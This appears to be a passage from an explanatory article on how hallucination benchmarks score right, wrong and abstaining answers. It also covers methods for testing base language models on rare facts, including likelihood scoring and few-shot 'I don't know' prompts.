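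The rule also deducts the same number of points for every mistake, so a wrong birthday counts as much as an invented criminal conviction, which could do far more harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but say this is impractical because harm depends on the use and the user. They defend stated targets as objective even if the values are somewhat arbitrary.

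They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. A model that writes "somewhere in western Norway" or "possibly Bergen" gives the reader useful information, but the grader must still assign the reply to one of the three. This is a serious limitation if, as Yona and colleagues propose, models should express uncertainty instead of abstaining.

An abstention can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that their test counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them (17%), usually about something related. For example, a model might say that it doesn't know Ragna Vollestrand and then describe a nonexistent geologist with a similar name, and the rule would not penalize that reply.

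Finally, the scoring rule can reward a model for separating what it knows from what it doesn't, but it can't give the model that ability. This limits what better scoring can achieve on its own, but it isn't a reason to keep rewarding guesses.

Artificial Analysis uses part of the idea in its general ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score, and the share of missed questions on which the model did not hallucinate makes up 5%. This combination has no fixed confidence target. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, a guess raises its expected score only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. For a model that has answered almost nothing correctly, the threshold is about 33%. The ranking therefore encourages weaker models to guess more, which a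 single stated target would avoid.

### Scoring a base model that was never offered abstention

Artificial Analysis gives models instructions without examples, which it describes as suited to instruction-tuned and chat models. A base model treats an instruction like "answer only if you are confident" as more text to continue. Researchers can test a base model on rare facts in three other ways, and the results mean different things.

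In generation tests, the model completes a sentence or answers a question after a few solved examples, and a grader checks what it wrote. If the model always answers, its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 100% whether it knows a tenth of the facts or nine tenths, leaving aside partially correct answers. Its net score is twice its accuracy minus 100. Pythia-1.4B answered 8.7% of PopQA questions correctly, so its net score there would be about −83 if it answered every question. Changing t would change such scores but not the order of the models, since none of them abstains. For base models in this format, these measures add no information beyond accuracy, and a high hallucination rate isn't evidence of overconfidence.

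In **likelihood scoring**, the researcher supplies the possible answers, and the model's probabilities determine which one counts as its choice. Suppose the correct answer is Molde, and after "Ragna Vollestrand was born in" a base model gives Bergen a probability of 0.20, Oslo 0.12, Molde 0.04, and Bodø and Tromsø 0.02 each.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Generation at temperature zero | Bergen, wrong |
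| Generation at temperature 1 | Molde in 4% of samples |
| Most likely of Molde, Bodø and Tromsø | Molde, right |
| Most likely of Molde, Bergen and Oslo | Bergen, wrong |

The result depends on which wrong options are listed. With Bodø and Tromsø on the list, the model passes, even though it would write a false birthplace in 96% of its sentences. Likelihood scoring can detect a weakly learned fact that generation would miss, so it is useful for testing what a model has retained. It can't measure how often the model fabricates, because it leaves out every answer that isn't on the list.

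Scoring listed answers by their probability can also favour short ones, since each further token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens corrects for length but may change which answer scores highest. Adding "I don't know" to the list doesn't make this a fair test of abstention, because that phrase is rare after "was born in" for any name, and the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested chose "none of the above" too rarely.

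**Examples that include "I don't know".** A few-shot prompt can make abstention a normal part of the document by including examples of it. TruthfulQA's standard prompt for generated answers has one, which answers a question about the square root of a banana with "I have no comment". This shows a model how to respond to nonsense, but not how to respond to a sensible question about an obscure person. To cover that case, some examples should answer "I don't know" to questions about real people whose details the model failed to produce in earlier tests.

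The model may copy the proportion of abstentions in its examples instead of the reason for them. If three of six examples end in "I don't know", it may give that answer half of the time whoever the question is about. A fair test would include famous, obscure and invented people and vary the number of "I don't know" examples. If the model abstained on 50% of invented names, abstaining on 48% of famous ones would indicate copying, while abstaining on only 5% would show that it distinguishes between them. In Guo and Tan's test, which had no "I don't know" examples, the base version of LLaMA-3-8B refused about as often on real subjects as on invented names.

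Researchers can also apply a confidence target without asking the model to abstain. They sample the same question many times and count the result as an abstention if the most common answer makes up less than a fraction t of the samples. This relies on the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models' short answers, and that calibration may not hold for obscure people. In the example above, Bergen would appear in about 20% of samples, so at t = 0.5 the model would score 0 instead of −1. That score would measure the model and the sampling procedure together. A user who generated a single sentence could still read that Vollestrand was born in Bergen.
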